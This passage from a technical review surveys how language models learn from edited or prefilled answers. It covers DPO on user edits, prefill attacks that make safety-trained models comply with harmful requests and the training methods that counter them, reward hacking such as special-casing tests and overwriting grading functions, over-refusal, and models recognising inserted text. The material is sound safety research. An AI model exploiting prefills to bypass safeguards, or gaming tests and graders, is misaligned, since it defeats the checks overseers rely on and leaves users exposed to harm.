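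The bound for DPO doesn't contain $\gamma$, but it assumes that users edit $y$ into $y'$ more often than the reverse in exact proportion to how much better $y'$ is. Someone who always removes a spelling mistake and never adds one violates this assumption. DPO also produced policies that repeated text until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to cut the repetitions before scoring. Llama 3's developers saw similar repetition and attributed it to tokens that appear in both answers, and edited pairs share many tokens. Combining the two losses worked much better than either alone for summaries, but no better than DPO for emails.

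### Content, style or avoidance

A policy trained on edits might learn the facts the editor added, the editor's way of writing, or only to avoid the phrases the editor removed. Because DPO can exaggerate the difference between two authors, it can give the policy more of the editor's style than the editor has. If the better answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the worse ones independently from $\pi_l$, then with unlimited data the loss is lowest at

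$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that when $\beta=1$ and the reference model writes the worse answers, the formula gives $\pi_w$, so the policy can do no better than the answers marked as better. At the more usual $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the policy opens 20 percent of its emails with a greeting and the editor's versions open with one 40 percent of the time, the trained policy would use a greeting more than 99.9 percent of the time. Real edits depend on the draft, and training stops long before this limit, but it still pushes the policy in the same direction. This amplification may help explain why *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) finds that preference training can work even when the better answers are weak.

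The CLAIR experiments provide some evidence against the idea that the policy learns only to avoid the deleted text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tried a loss that lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the draft's more. On revised pairs, it reduced accuracy by 5.2 points on the June benchmark and 3.6 on the August one, so moving away from the deleted text wasn't enough. Imitating the revisions alone gave at most a small gain, so the policy seems to have needed both versions. After training, the policy still gave higher probability to drafts than to their revisions on held-out pairs, so it hadn't learned to write like the editor.

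The editor's effect on answer length, one aspect of style, depended on the training method. With APO-zero, answers grew by 520 characters after training on revisions and by 484 after training on policy-written pairs, so the editor made little difference. With DPO, they grew by 966 and 341 characters, respectively.

Misra and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that a policy can learn style, because the hidden preferences concerned style and the test used new articles. The main results also held when a different language model simulated the user at test time, so the policy had learned more than the quirks of the original one. However, it sometimes applied the wrong style, writing questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis. *DoubleAgents* (2025), an assistant that learns from users' changes to emails, is designed to separate style from content before learning.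 It prompts a language model to summarise each edit and ignore changes to facts such as dates.

RLHF-V's corrections are the most relevant data on content, since people replaced false details with true ones. But a model could make fewer false claims by reading images better or by avoiding objects that models often invent. Yu and colleagues measured how much more often models invented common objects in scenes where those objects are typical, such as a person in a street. The increase was 1.7 points for their model and 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5. They didn't report the figure for their model before training, so the corrections may not explain its smaller increase.

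Researchers could tell the three kinds of learning apart by measuring how training changes the probability of four phrases: the one the editor deleted, the editor's replacement, the same correction in the policy's usual wording, and an unrelated fact in the editor's style. If the policy had learned the content of the correction, the version in its usual wording would also become more likely. If the unrelated fact became more likely, that would indicate that the policy had learned the editor's style. If only the deleted phrase's probability changed, the policy would have learned little more than to avoid that phrase.

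## Training data made by prefilling the model's answer

A developer can steer a model's answer by prefilling its first words. The model or a teacher continues from this opening, and a filter discards continuations that fail some check. The developer then decides whether to keep the opening in the training sample and, if so, whether to include it in the loss.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on an essay. Without a prefill, the model criticises the essay 5 percent of the time and otherwise praises it. A developer prefills "I'll be blunt." and the model continues, "The second paragraph contradicts the first." The model writes this opening by itself only once in 1,000 answers, but after it, the model criticises the essay 90 percent of the time. The filter keeps only critical continuations. The table shows what perfect training would achieve if the model had separate parameters for each context.

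| Treatment of the opening | Training target | Trained model's answer without a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and trained on | "I'll be blunt. The second paragraph contradicts the first." | Always opens with "I'll be blunt" and criticises |
| Kept and masked | The criticism, given the words "I'll be blunt" | Still criticises about 5 percent of the time |
| Removed | The criticism, given only the user's request | Always criticises, with no announcement |

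The same text can therefore teach a model to start bluntly, to continue well if someone else starts bluntly, or to be blunt unprompted. With $x$ for the prompt, $s$ for the opening and $y$ for the continuation, the three losses are

$$-\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,s),\qquad -\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,s),\qquad -\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

As with any text the policy wrote itself, unfiltered continuations by the untrained policy $\pi_0$ exert no average push under the masked loss, so only the filter or a better author gives the model something to learn. When the developer removes the opening, the average loss on the same continuations is

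$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\text{constant}$$

Minimising it trains the policy to behave without the opening as it previously did with the opening, which researchers call context distillation. This works only if the continuation makes sense on its own. In the running example, deleting the teacher's A would leave a calculation with no starting point.

### Recovering from a harmful opening

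Models that normally refuse harmful requests often comply once someone prefills the first few words of a compliant answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. In the extreme case, a model would give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and each later token, given those before it, a probability of 1. It would never write the answer by itself, but it would write all the rest if someone prefilled that first token.

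A test on the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, supports this. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its answers were prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Normal training rarely teaches more than that, because people don't write examples that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom starts a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

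Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse harmful requests even after a harmful answer had begun. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal from the model itself and a harmful answer from a copy they had fine-tuned to comply. Half of the time, the refusal directly followed the request. Otherwise, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, with no transition between them. They computed the loss only on the refusal, so the harmful opening served only as context. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to ordinary requests.

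When the researchers prefilled 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful response 42 to 57 percent of the time, while the retrained model did so 3 to 5 percent of the time. The test openings came from another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the retrained model had not just learned to recognise the style of its training openings. Retraining slightly lowered the model's win rate on ordinary instructions, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

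Preference training can also affect later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did, and the paper attributes the model's better resistance to prefilled openings to this. The model may already have the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn deep inside such an answer reveals a clear signal of harm in the model's hidden state, much stronger than the signal at the answer's own tokens.

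### A token for starting again

When a model abruptly refuses partway through an answer, the user can still see the harmful opening. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write a special reset token and then answer again from the beginning. The serving software removes everything before the token from the user's view, but the model can still read it while writing the new answer.

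In supervised training, a safety classifier first finds an unsafe opening within a harmful answer. The model then learns to follow this opening with the reset token and a safe answer, while a mask excludes the opening from the loss. Preference training comes next, with two kinds of pairs:

- After an unsafe opening, a reset followed by a safe answer is better than continuing.
- After a safe opening, continuing is better than a reset followed by an unsafe answer.

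The two answers in each pair share an opening, so the opening cancels out of the DPO loss, as calculated earlier. The model therefore learns from these pairs when to reset, but no pair directly compares a safe opening with an unsafe one.

The supervised stage taught the models to recover from a bad opening, but they mostly did so when someone else had written it. On 1,033 harmful prompts, the Llama-3-8B model reset in 0.2 percent of its answers with no prefill and in 66.7 percent when an attacker prefilled a compliant opening. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 2.4 and 56.7 percent. This is close to what we would expect from masking the opening if the parameters were separate.

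After preference training, Llama reset in 49.9 percent of its answers to the same prompts without a prefill, and in 98.9 percent with one. Without a prefill, 1.5 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2 percent after ordinary preference training. With a prefill, 2.6 percent were unsafe, compared with 85.0 percent. Gemma improved less, from 10.8 to 6.1 percent without a prefill and from 50.4 to 11.6 percent with one. On harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

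Restarting a long answer because of one bad sentence is wasteful, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model return to any point in the answer and replace what follows. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens this correction by having the model name the type of violation and indicate how far to go back. It also found that a model trained on data made with the earlier paper's method performed much worse in general conversation than a standard instruction-tuned model, so the synthetic samples can lower quality outside safety.

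### Flawed reasoning as an opening

Reasoning models write their working before they answer, so a prefilled opening can also contain a bad argument. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prefilled several models with the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. This lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's share of safe answers to harmful requests from 57.8 to 45.1 percent. Prefilling it with the opening of a safer model's reasoning instead raised the share to 71.2 percent.

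Their method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning to train models to overcome such openings. The training set contained 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that models might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the safety prompts came with 500 words of prefilled reasoning that favoured compliance if the request was harmful and refusal if it was harmless. The policy wrote 16 continuations, and the reward depended on the final answer. A mask excluded the prefilled words from the update.

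The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Each figure for the trained models is an average over three runs.

| Test of the 8B Llama model | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, after unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
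| Helpful answers to harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model safer partly by teaching it to refuse indiscriminately, which RECAP avoided. When an attacker replaced the entire reasoning, 98.1 percent of answers were safe with RECAP, compared with 70.3 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. In a test on a Qwen model, flawed reasoning from a small Llama model worked about as well for training as reasoning from a Qwen-based one.

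When Peng and colleagues instead prefilled safe reasoning, the trained model ended up less safe than with ordinary reinforcement learning. They explain that the policy could earn its reward by following the opening, so it didn't learn to correct anything. The policy could often succeed on these safety prompts without help, and a safe opening only made the task easier, whereas good openings in PrefixRL and POPE let the policy solve problems it otherwise almost never solved.

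### Whether the models begin badly more often

Masking the loss on a prefilled bad opening keeps training from directly teaching the model to write it, but the model might still begin badly more often once it has learned to recover. In reinforcement learning, if the policy writes an answer that starts with unsafe reasoning and ends in a proper refusal, the reward for the answer also reinforces the unsafe start.

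Each table cell shows the percentage of harmful answers from the comparison model, then an arrow, then the percentage from the model trained to recover. The tests and judges differ, so only figures within the same cell are comparable.

| Experiment | With a bad opening prefilled | With the model's own opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 57.0 → 4.5 | 54.9 → 11.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 85.0 → 2.6 | 5.2 → 1.5 |
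| Peng and colleagues, 8B Llama | 20.8 → 1.3 | 3.2 → 0.3 |

In the first row, the figures for the model's own openings are high because the researchers tried many sampling settings and scored the most harmful answer to each request. The drop suggests the model wasn't more inclined to open its answers harmfully. But half of its training examples taught it to refuse immediately, and the comparison model had no extra training on refusals, so the masked openings may have contributed little to the drop.

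In the reset experiment, Zhang and colleagues also lowered the reset token's logit by up to 20, which makes resets much rarer. Unsafe answers only doubled, to about 3 percent, still below the ordinary model's 5.2 percent. If the model had learned to start carelessly and rely on resets, suppressing them should have increased unsafe answers more. The result also suggests that most resets were unnecessary, since they occurred in half of the answers but prevented violations in only one or two percent. In one example, the model refused, reset and then refused again.

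With RECAP, safety rose and then fell as Peng and colleagues prefilled more of the harmful prompts. When they prefilled all of them, the policy did worse than at intermediate proportions, though still better than with no prefills. Training had not taught it to write the flawed openings, but it no longer learned to start safe reasoning by itself because it had stopped practising good openings.

After training with half of the prompts prefilled, the model questioned its own reasoning in 74.2 percent of its answers to disguised harmful requests, compared with 43.9 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. It wrote these answers without a prefill. The model may have checked its work more often, or it may have started more answers in a way that needed correction. In one answer, it deciphered a disguised request for weapon parts before recognising that it should refuse. Scores for the final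 answer can't separate the two explanations. A direct test would rate only the first few sentences of answers written without a prefill.

### Stock openings in supervised data

Developers often delete phrases such as "Certainly! Here's a clear explanation" from training answers. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) tested this practice in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* by adding such phrases to 0, 25, 50 or 100 percent of the samples. They used LoRA to fine-tune models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 600 to 1,000 examples per subject. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores.

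| Samples with a stock phrase | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Resisting disguised requests | Factual multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.7 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| 25% | 69.3 | 67.3 | 62.8 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 70.0 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 53.0 |
| 100% | 72.3 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 47.5 |

Tomar and colleagues conclude that the phrases help with safety and mathematical reasoning but not with coding or factual questions. The largest gain in school mathematics was 6.6 points, from 65.7 to 72.3, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3 points with all phrases included, and the smallest model lost 3.3. Each mathematics test had 300 questions, and each setting had one training run. If the scores were independent, the 6.6-point gain would have a standard error of almost four points.

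The paper is also unclear about whether its experiment concerns the openings of answers. It discusses phrases at the start of a response, but its formula puts them before the user's problem and leaves the answer unchanged. If the formula is correct, the experiment changes the context in which the model learns to answer, but not how it learns to begin an answer.

The token losses raise a related doubt because they suggest that the model barely learned the stock phrases. Tomar and colleagues found losses of roughly 9 to 13 on many words in these phrases, compared with 2 to 4 on the average token, and argue that these words therefore strongly influence training. But in mathematics, "Certainly" had an average loss of 12.6, which corresponds to a probability of about three in a million. Four of the five stock phrases began with that word, so a model that had learned to write them would have given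 it a probability near 0.8.

Qi and colleagues give clearer evidence that an answer's opening matters when developers fine-tune a model that already has stock openings. Such a model is likely to begin ordinary answers with words like "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while many datasets begin directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients on the first few tokens, which Qi and colleagues suspect also disrupt the model's tendency to open with a refusal. After ten updates on harmless data, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 13.6 percent when the data was database queries, and to 22.1 percent when it was dialogue summaries.

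To protect the opening, they changed the loss so that each token's coefficient shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the original model:

$$c_t=\frac{2}{1+\left(\pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{original}}(y_t)\right)^{\beta_t}}$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. The value of $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its coefficient is therefore 0.02 at the second position but 0.89 after the fifth. With this loss, the rate of harmful answers after full fine-tuning was 3.2 percent on both datasets, compared with 15.4 and 23.4 percent under the usual loss, while performance on the new tasks was nearly unchanged.

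### Removing the instruction that shaped the answer

A developer can also elicit a behaviour with an instruction in the prompt. If the developer removes the instruction before training, the model learns to give the elicited answer without being asked. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* shows that this method can teach unwanted behaviour even when every training answer looks acceptable.

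The experiment was about reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. For example, a coding model might write a special case to pass an incorrect test. The researchers generated solutions under a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded every solution that contained a hack, removed the encouragement from the prompt and trained the model on the remaining solutions. The model then hacked more often, although the training and test problems came from the same distribution.

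The accepted solutions still contained reasoning shaped by the original prompt. According to figures added to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. Many of the others looked harmless. The filter had checked only the results, but training also reinforced the reasoning behind them.

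Suppose that 10 percent of a model's reasoning normally concentrates on passing tests, and that encouragement raises this to 60 percent. The model hacks half of the time after such reasoning and 5 percent of the time otherwise. Before training, it hacks in $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.05=9.5$ percent of its answers. Among the encouraged answers that pass the filter, the share that concentrates on tests is

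$$\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.95}\approx 44\%$$

If the model learns test-focused reasoning but still behaves the same way after each kind of reasoning, it will hack in about 25 percent of its answers. Training on honest solutions also makes the model more likely to answer honestly after test-focused reasoning, which reduces hacking. Hacking rose in the real experiment, which suggests that the change in reasoning had the larger effect.

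Reversing the two prompts can prevent the problem. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers paired with an instruction that permits it. According to the forum version, the method swaps the prompts just before computing the loss and repeats the cycle throughout training. This reduced several kinds of misbehaviour that flawed rewards would otherwise have taught, including flattering users, writing code for incorrect tests and overwriting the function that graded the code.

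The method depends on leaving the mismatch uncorrected. Correcting for the change of prompt with exact likelihood ratios would make the average update the same as if the policy had written the answers under the permissive instruction, which would remove the benefit of generating better answers.

**The gap between instruction and answer.** Experiments on answer length suggest a common explanation for these results. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts with answers of a chosen length, and added an instruction to each prompt asking for shorter or longer answers. Write $L_{\text{data}}$ for the average length of the training answers and $L_{\text{asked}}$ for the length that the original model produced under the instruction. Averaged over several test instructions, the change was roughly

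$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}\approx\left(\frac{L_{\text{data}}}{L_{\text{asked}}}\right)^{1/2}$$

When the training answers were a quarter as long as those the instruction normally produced, training made the model's answers about half as long. In general, the model's answer length was multiplied by the ratio of training length to normal length, raised to a power that ranged from 0.42 to 0.47 across five models. When the instruction asked for answers shorter than those in the training data, training made the model's answers longer.

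By this account, removing the encouragement to hack from the prompt leaves reasoning that focuses on tests more than it would have under the bare prompt, so the model learns to focus on tests more. Recontextualisation pairs good behaviour with an instruction that would elicit worse behaviour, so the model learns to behave better than it otherwise would under that instruction.

The gap controls the average behaviour better than the extremes. When the test instruction asked for very short answers, the model's answers were 19 percent shorter than the original model's after the best mismatched training, and 20 percent shorter after training with no added instruction. Strong mismatches also taught the model to ignore instructions. Training on short answers to requests for very long ones reduced the spread of answer lengths across test instructions, measured as the standard deviation divided by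 the mean, from 0.81 to 0.29. In a separate test with 100 honest coding solutions, the choice of training instruction made little difference to reward hacking. The relation is well supported for length, but it may not hold for every behaviour.

### Which commercial models accept prefilled answers

Prefilling used to be an ordinary feature for Anthropic's customers. An older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it to skip introductions, enforce a data format and keep a character consistent in role-play. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 now return an error if a request contains a prefilled answer, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. Anthropic's API reference still describes prefilling for models that support it.

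*Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many model providers, lists DeepSeek's chat model as accepting prefilled answers. The page's example response dates from August 2024, so the page is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the whole text and can prefill anything. When a closed model rejects prefills, customers who want to synthesise data have to elicit the behaviour with an instruction, then decide whether to keep that instruction in training.

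## Tests of whether models recognise text they did not write

Training samples do not label who wrote each token, but the text itself may contain signs of its author. If the policy represents a teacher's words differently from its own, what it learns from continuing a teacher's opening may work best after text that looks like the teacher's.

The earlier formula for shared parameters shows how this could happen. In the final layer of a network, the overlap between two contexts is the inner product of their hidden states. Suppose the teacher and the policy each write the same step in their own words. The hidden state is $c+s$ after the policy's version and $c-s$ after the teacher's, where $c$ represents the content, $s$ represents authorship and the two are perpendicular. Training after the teacher's version then affects the logits after the policy's version by only a fraction

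$$\frac{\|c\|^2-\|s\|^2}{\|c\|^2+\|s\|^2}$$

of its effect after the teacher's version. The fraction is 0.8 if $s$ is a third as long as $c$, and zero if they are equally long.

If the policy and the teacher write exactly the same tokens after the same prompt, the hidden states are identical, so recognition can reduce transfer only when their texts differ. A very unusual opening should be just as foreign to the policy whether the policy sampled it or a teacher inserted it.

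An experiment on recognition may provide evidence that a text is improbable to the model, that the model represents the text as not its own, or that the model acts on that representation. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### Improbable text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions on answers that five chat models gave to the same 20 questions. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been through chat training, showed no such difference. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

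Part of the explanation is surprise, $S=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave a token before reading it. If $H$ is the entropy before the token and $H'$ the entropy after it, the results fit

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

with $a$ positive. For tokens that the model samples itself, $S$ equals $H$ on average, so the first term averages zero. A foreign token is often more surprising than that, which raises the entropy of the next prediction. The constant $\beta$ was strongly negative in chat format and near zero elsewhere, so entropy fell in a chat even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. When G. and Lindsey pushed the model's activations towards those typical of high surprise, its entropy rose, which shows that the model uses this signal.

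Surprise alone could produce these results, without the model representing an author. A comparison by G. and Lindsey suggests that more than surprise is involved. They took conversations in the same chat format and replaced the model's turns with turns by a much smaller model. The activation directions that tracked entropy and surprise in the replacement turns were nearly perpendicular to those in the model's own turns. This resembles the case where $s$ is large, but it concerns only a few features of the hidden state, and the smaller model's text probably also differed in quality.

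### An internal direction for authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, looked directly for a representation of authorship. They showed Llama3-8B-Instruct one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. It told its own texts from human ones with 52 to 66 percent accuracy on four datasets, while the base model was at chance.

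The chat model didn't seem to use probability to judge which text was its own. On one dataset, picking the text it found more probable would have distinguished its own text from the human text in 99 percent of pairs. Yet across all the comparisons, the correlation between relative probability and the model's judgement never exceeded 0.16.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the direction by taking 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and subtracting its average activations for human texts from those for its own. They then removed components related to simple answer words such as "yes" and "me". Adding the resulting vector at a middle layer made the model claim nearly every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny nearly every text. Removing the direction from the model's activations reduced its claims of authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent.

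In another test, researchers edited only the activations on the text being judged, not those at the answer position. This also changed the model's verdict, so researchers can make the same words seem to the model more or less like its own.

The direction may represent something broader than one model's authorship. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to equal length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from human writing, but mostly could not distinguish it from other chat models' writing. The texts that activated the direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. A policy might therefore classify another chat model's opening as its own text and a terse human proof as someone else's.

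### Words the model did not intend

A model can also check a word against what it was about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident.

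Lindsey then repeated the test after adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the forced word. The vector was the model's activations when asked about bread, minus its average activations for 100 other words. With the vector added, the model disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the follow-up question, after the forced word, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations, which contain a prediction of its answer, instead of relying only on the visible text.

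Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the parts of the network that retrieve information from earlier tokens, compare the word with the model's earlier prediction. The experiment used only 50 sentence-word pairs and very few prompt wordings. Models also never encounter injected vectors in normal training.

G. and Lindsey found, without injecting a concept, that Llama 3.1 70B makes a similar comparison. They asked the model to think of a food, prefilled "Haggis is" and later asked whether someone had prefilled the answer. Across five such topics, the model's probability of answering yes ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

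This worked even when they replaced the activations after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it is about to give a verdict. The part of the replacement that carried surprise did not affect the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. Registering text as improbable and reporting it as foreign can therefore depend on different mechanisms. Nobody asks the model for a verdict during ordinary training, so the mechanism behind the reports may matter less there than the change in entropy, which occurs without a question.

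### Prefill awareness

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own output from inserted or altered text in the assistant's turns. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether indie or blockbuster games are better. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

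They inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice, then asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own. When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged 34 percent of inserted reasoning, 35 percent of inserted answer openings and 9 percent of inserted earlier turns. It flagged none of its untouched answers. These rates depend on the question, and letting the model reason before answering raised them substantially.

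Opus 4.5 had written these insertions itself when instructed to argue for a given option. Wang and colleagues also had other models rephrase the insertions without changing the argument. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged the text, and the odds that it returned to its usual answer or at least moved away from the inserted one.

| Change to the inserted text | Odds of flagging it | Odds of returning |
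|---|---|---|
| Another model rephrases it | × 4.7 | × 1.6 |
| It opposes the usual preference | × 1.7 | × 32 |

In the preferred analysis, which allows for differences between questions, rephrasing had almost no effect on whether the model returned to its usual answer. That return therefore depends on the preference expressed in the inserted text, while style mainly determines whether this model reports the insertion. The other Claude models followed the same pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash flagged text mainly because of the preference the text expressed, and rephrasing made no difference.

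Making the insertions more typical of the model had the opposite effect. When Opus 4.5 saw five of its ordinary answers before writing the insertions, its detection rates fell from 34 to 6 percent, from 35 to 0 percent and from 9 to 0 percent. The inserted text still argued against the model's preferences, and the rate of return fell by less.

The clearest case of a model rejecting inserted text without recognising it as inserted came from questions about ethics and the model's own conduct. Opus 4.5 rejected the position in inserted reasoning 87 percent of the time on these questions, compared with 49 percent on harmless ones. But its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion (the average of its accuracy on inserted and untouched text) was only 53 percent, close to chance, compared with 67 percent on the harmless questions. When it objected, it usually blamed the question or treated the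 inserted text as its own mistake. Likewise, a policy that abandons a teacher's opening may just prefer another approach, without recognising that it did not write the opening.

**Agent transcripts.** When models were asked whether they had written the earlier turns of longer transcripts, superficial cues strongly influenced their answers. Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80 percent on software repair and 52 percent on ordinary chats, where chance is 50 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 41 percent on software repair and 74 percent on chats. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were also more likely to say an attempt at a software task was theirs if it had succeeded.

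The testing software accidentally created one cue by appending tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The tags didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but Opus 4.5 could read them and sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Leaving the tags in shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on software tasks. Spliced training samples can contain similar traces, such as a command format that changes where the author changes.

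Wang and colleagues also replaced single turns in existing conversations, so that all models saw the same material. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement. Therefore, if a model in training does not mention that it didn't write the opening of a text, it may still have noticed.

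### From recognition to learning

None of these tests trains a model on the spliced text, so they can't show whether recognition reduces transfer. A network may contain a clear signal of authorship that has little influence on how it solves a problem. The signal could even be useful, since the remedy for self-delusion requires a model to distinguish its own choices from an informed teacher's.

Training can also change how foreign a text seems. If the policy imitates the teacher's openings, they become more typical of its own writing, as happened when LUFFY's policy began to write like DeepSeek-R1. Training does not directly make a masked opening more typical, so it may continue to seem foreign throughout.

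PrefixRL is the closest existing training experiment. Setlur and colleagues found that Qwen's openings helped a Llama model about as much as its own. This is evidence against a large penalty for using another author's text, but they didn't measure whether the model recognised which openings it had written, and Qwen's openings may have contained better steps that made up for any penalty. Their theorem on the amount of training includes a penalty for traces that are improbable under the base model, but no term for authorship.

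Those models had 4 and 8 billion parameters. The entropy effect grows with model size, so a larger policy might distinguish more sharply between its own text and a teacher's, and the good transfer seen in small models may not occur in larger ones.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. In all but one case, this fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy at recognising its own text to about chance. Training the model to recognise its text then removed most of the misalignment, but so did three comparison treatments, including training on general-knowledge questions. Because training can erase this ability, an experiment on transfer would need to measure it repeatedly.

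### An experiment on recognition and transfer

A direct test would train policies on masked foreign openings and measure how transfer varies with how foreign the openings seem. No published study appears to have done this, including the 2026 work on prefill awareness and PrefixRL. The main difficulty is that foreign text is usually also improbable, so the experiment needs openings in which the two properties vary independently.

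| | Probable to the policy | Improbable to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Seems like its own** | A typical sample from the policy | A rare sample in its usual style |
| **Seems foreign** | Predictable text in another model's style | Surprising text in another model's style |

All four versions of an opening should contain the same key step and give the untrained policy the same chance of finishing the problem. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a more useful opening for a more familiar one. They would measure surprise from token probabilities and foreignness with a hidden-state probe trained on other texts. They would also record how often the policy abandons the opening, as a behavioural measure. Predictable foreign text may be hard to obtain, in which case the researchers could compare openings across a range of surprise and foreignness scores.

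Each version needs separate training runs, because the policy could otherwise learn a step from one version and use it after another. Training would use only problems with openings, as in Setlur and colleagues' tests of back-generalization. Transfer could then be the gain in success without an opening divided by the gain with one:

$$T=\frac{\Delta_{\text{alone}}}{\Delta_{\text{assisted}}}$$

In the running example with separate parameters, assisted success rises from 0.5 to 1 and unaided success from 0.0005 to 0.001, so $T=0.001$. If recognising foreign openings makes the policy's learning specific to them, then among equally surprising openings, $T$ should be lower for the more foreign ones. If $T$ falls only as surprise rises, the fall isn't caused by the policy recognising who wrote the opening.

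The researchers should also test how the trained policy continues from the key step written in its own words. It may continue well from there but still almost never choose the step by itself. If they measure only its success without an opening, they can't tell this problem from a failure to apply what it learned by continuing the teacher's text.

The self-authorship direction allows a stricter version of the experiment. Researchers would train two policies on the same openings, adding the direction to one policy's activations on the openings and subtracting it from the other's. They would then test both policies with unmodified activations. The words, their usefulness and their original probability would be the same for both, so higher transfer in the first policy would be good evidence that representing the text as its own matters. Adding a random vector of the same length to a third policy's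 activations during training would show how much the disturbance itself affects learning.
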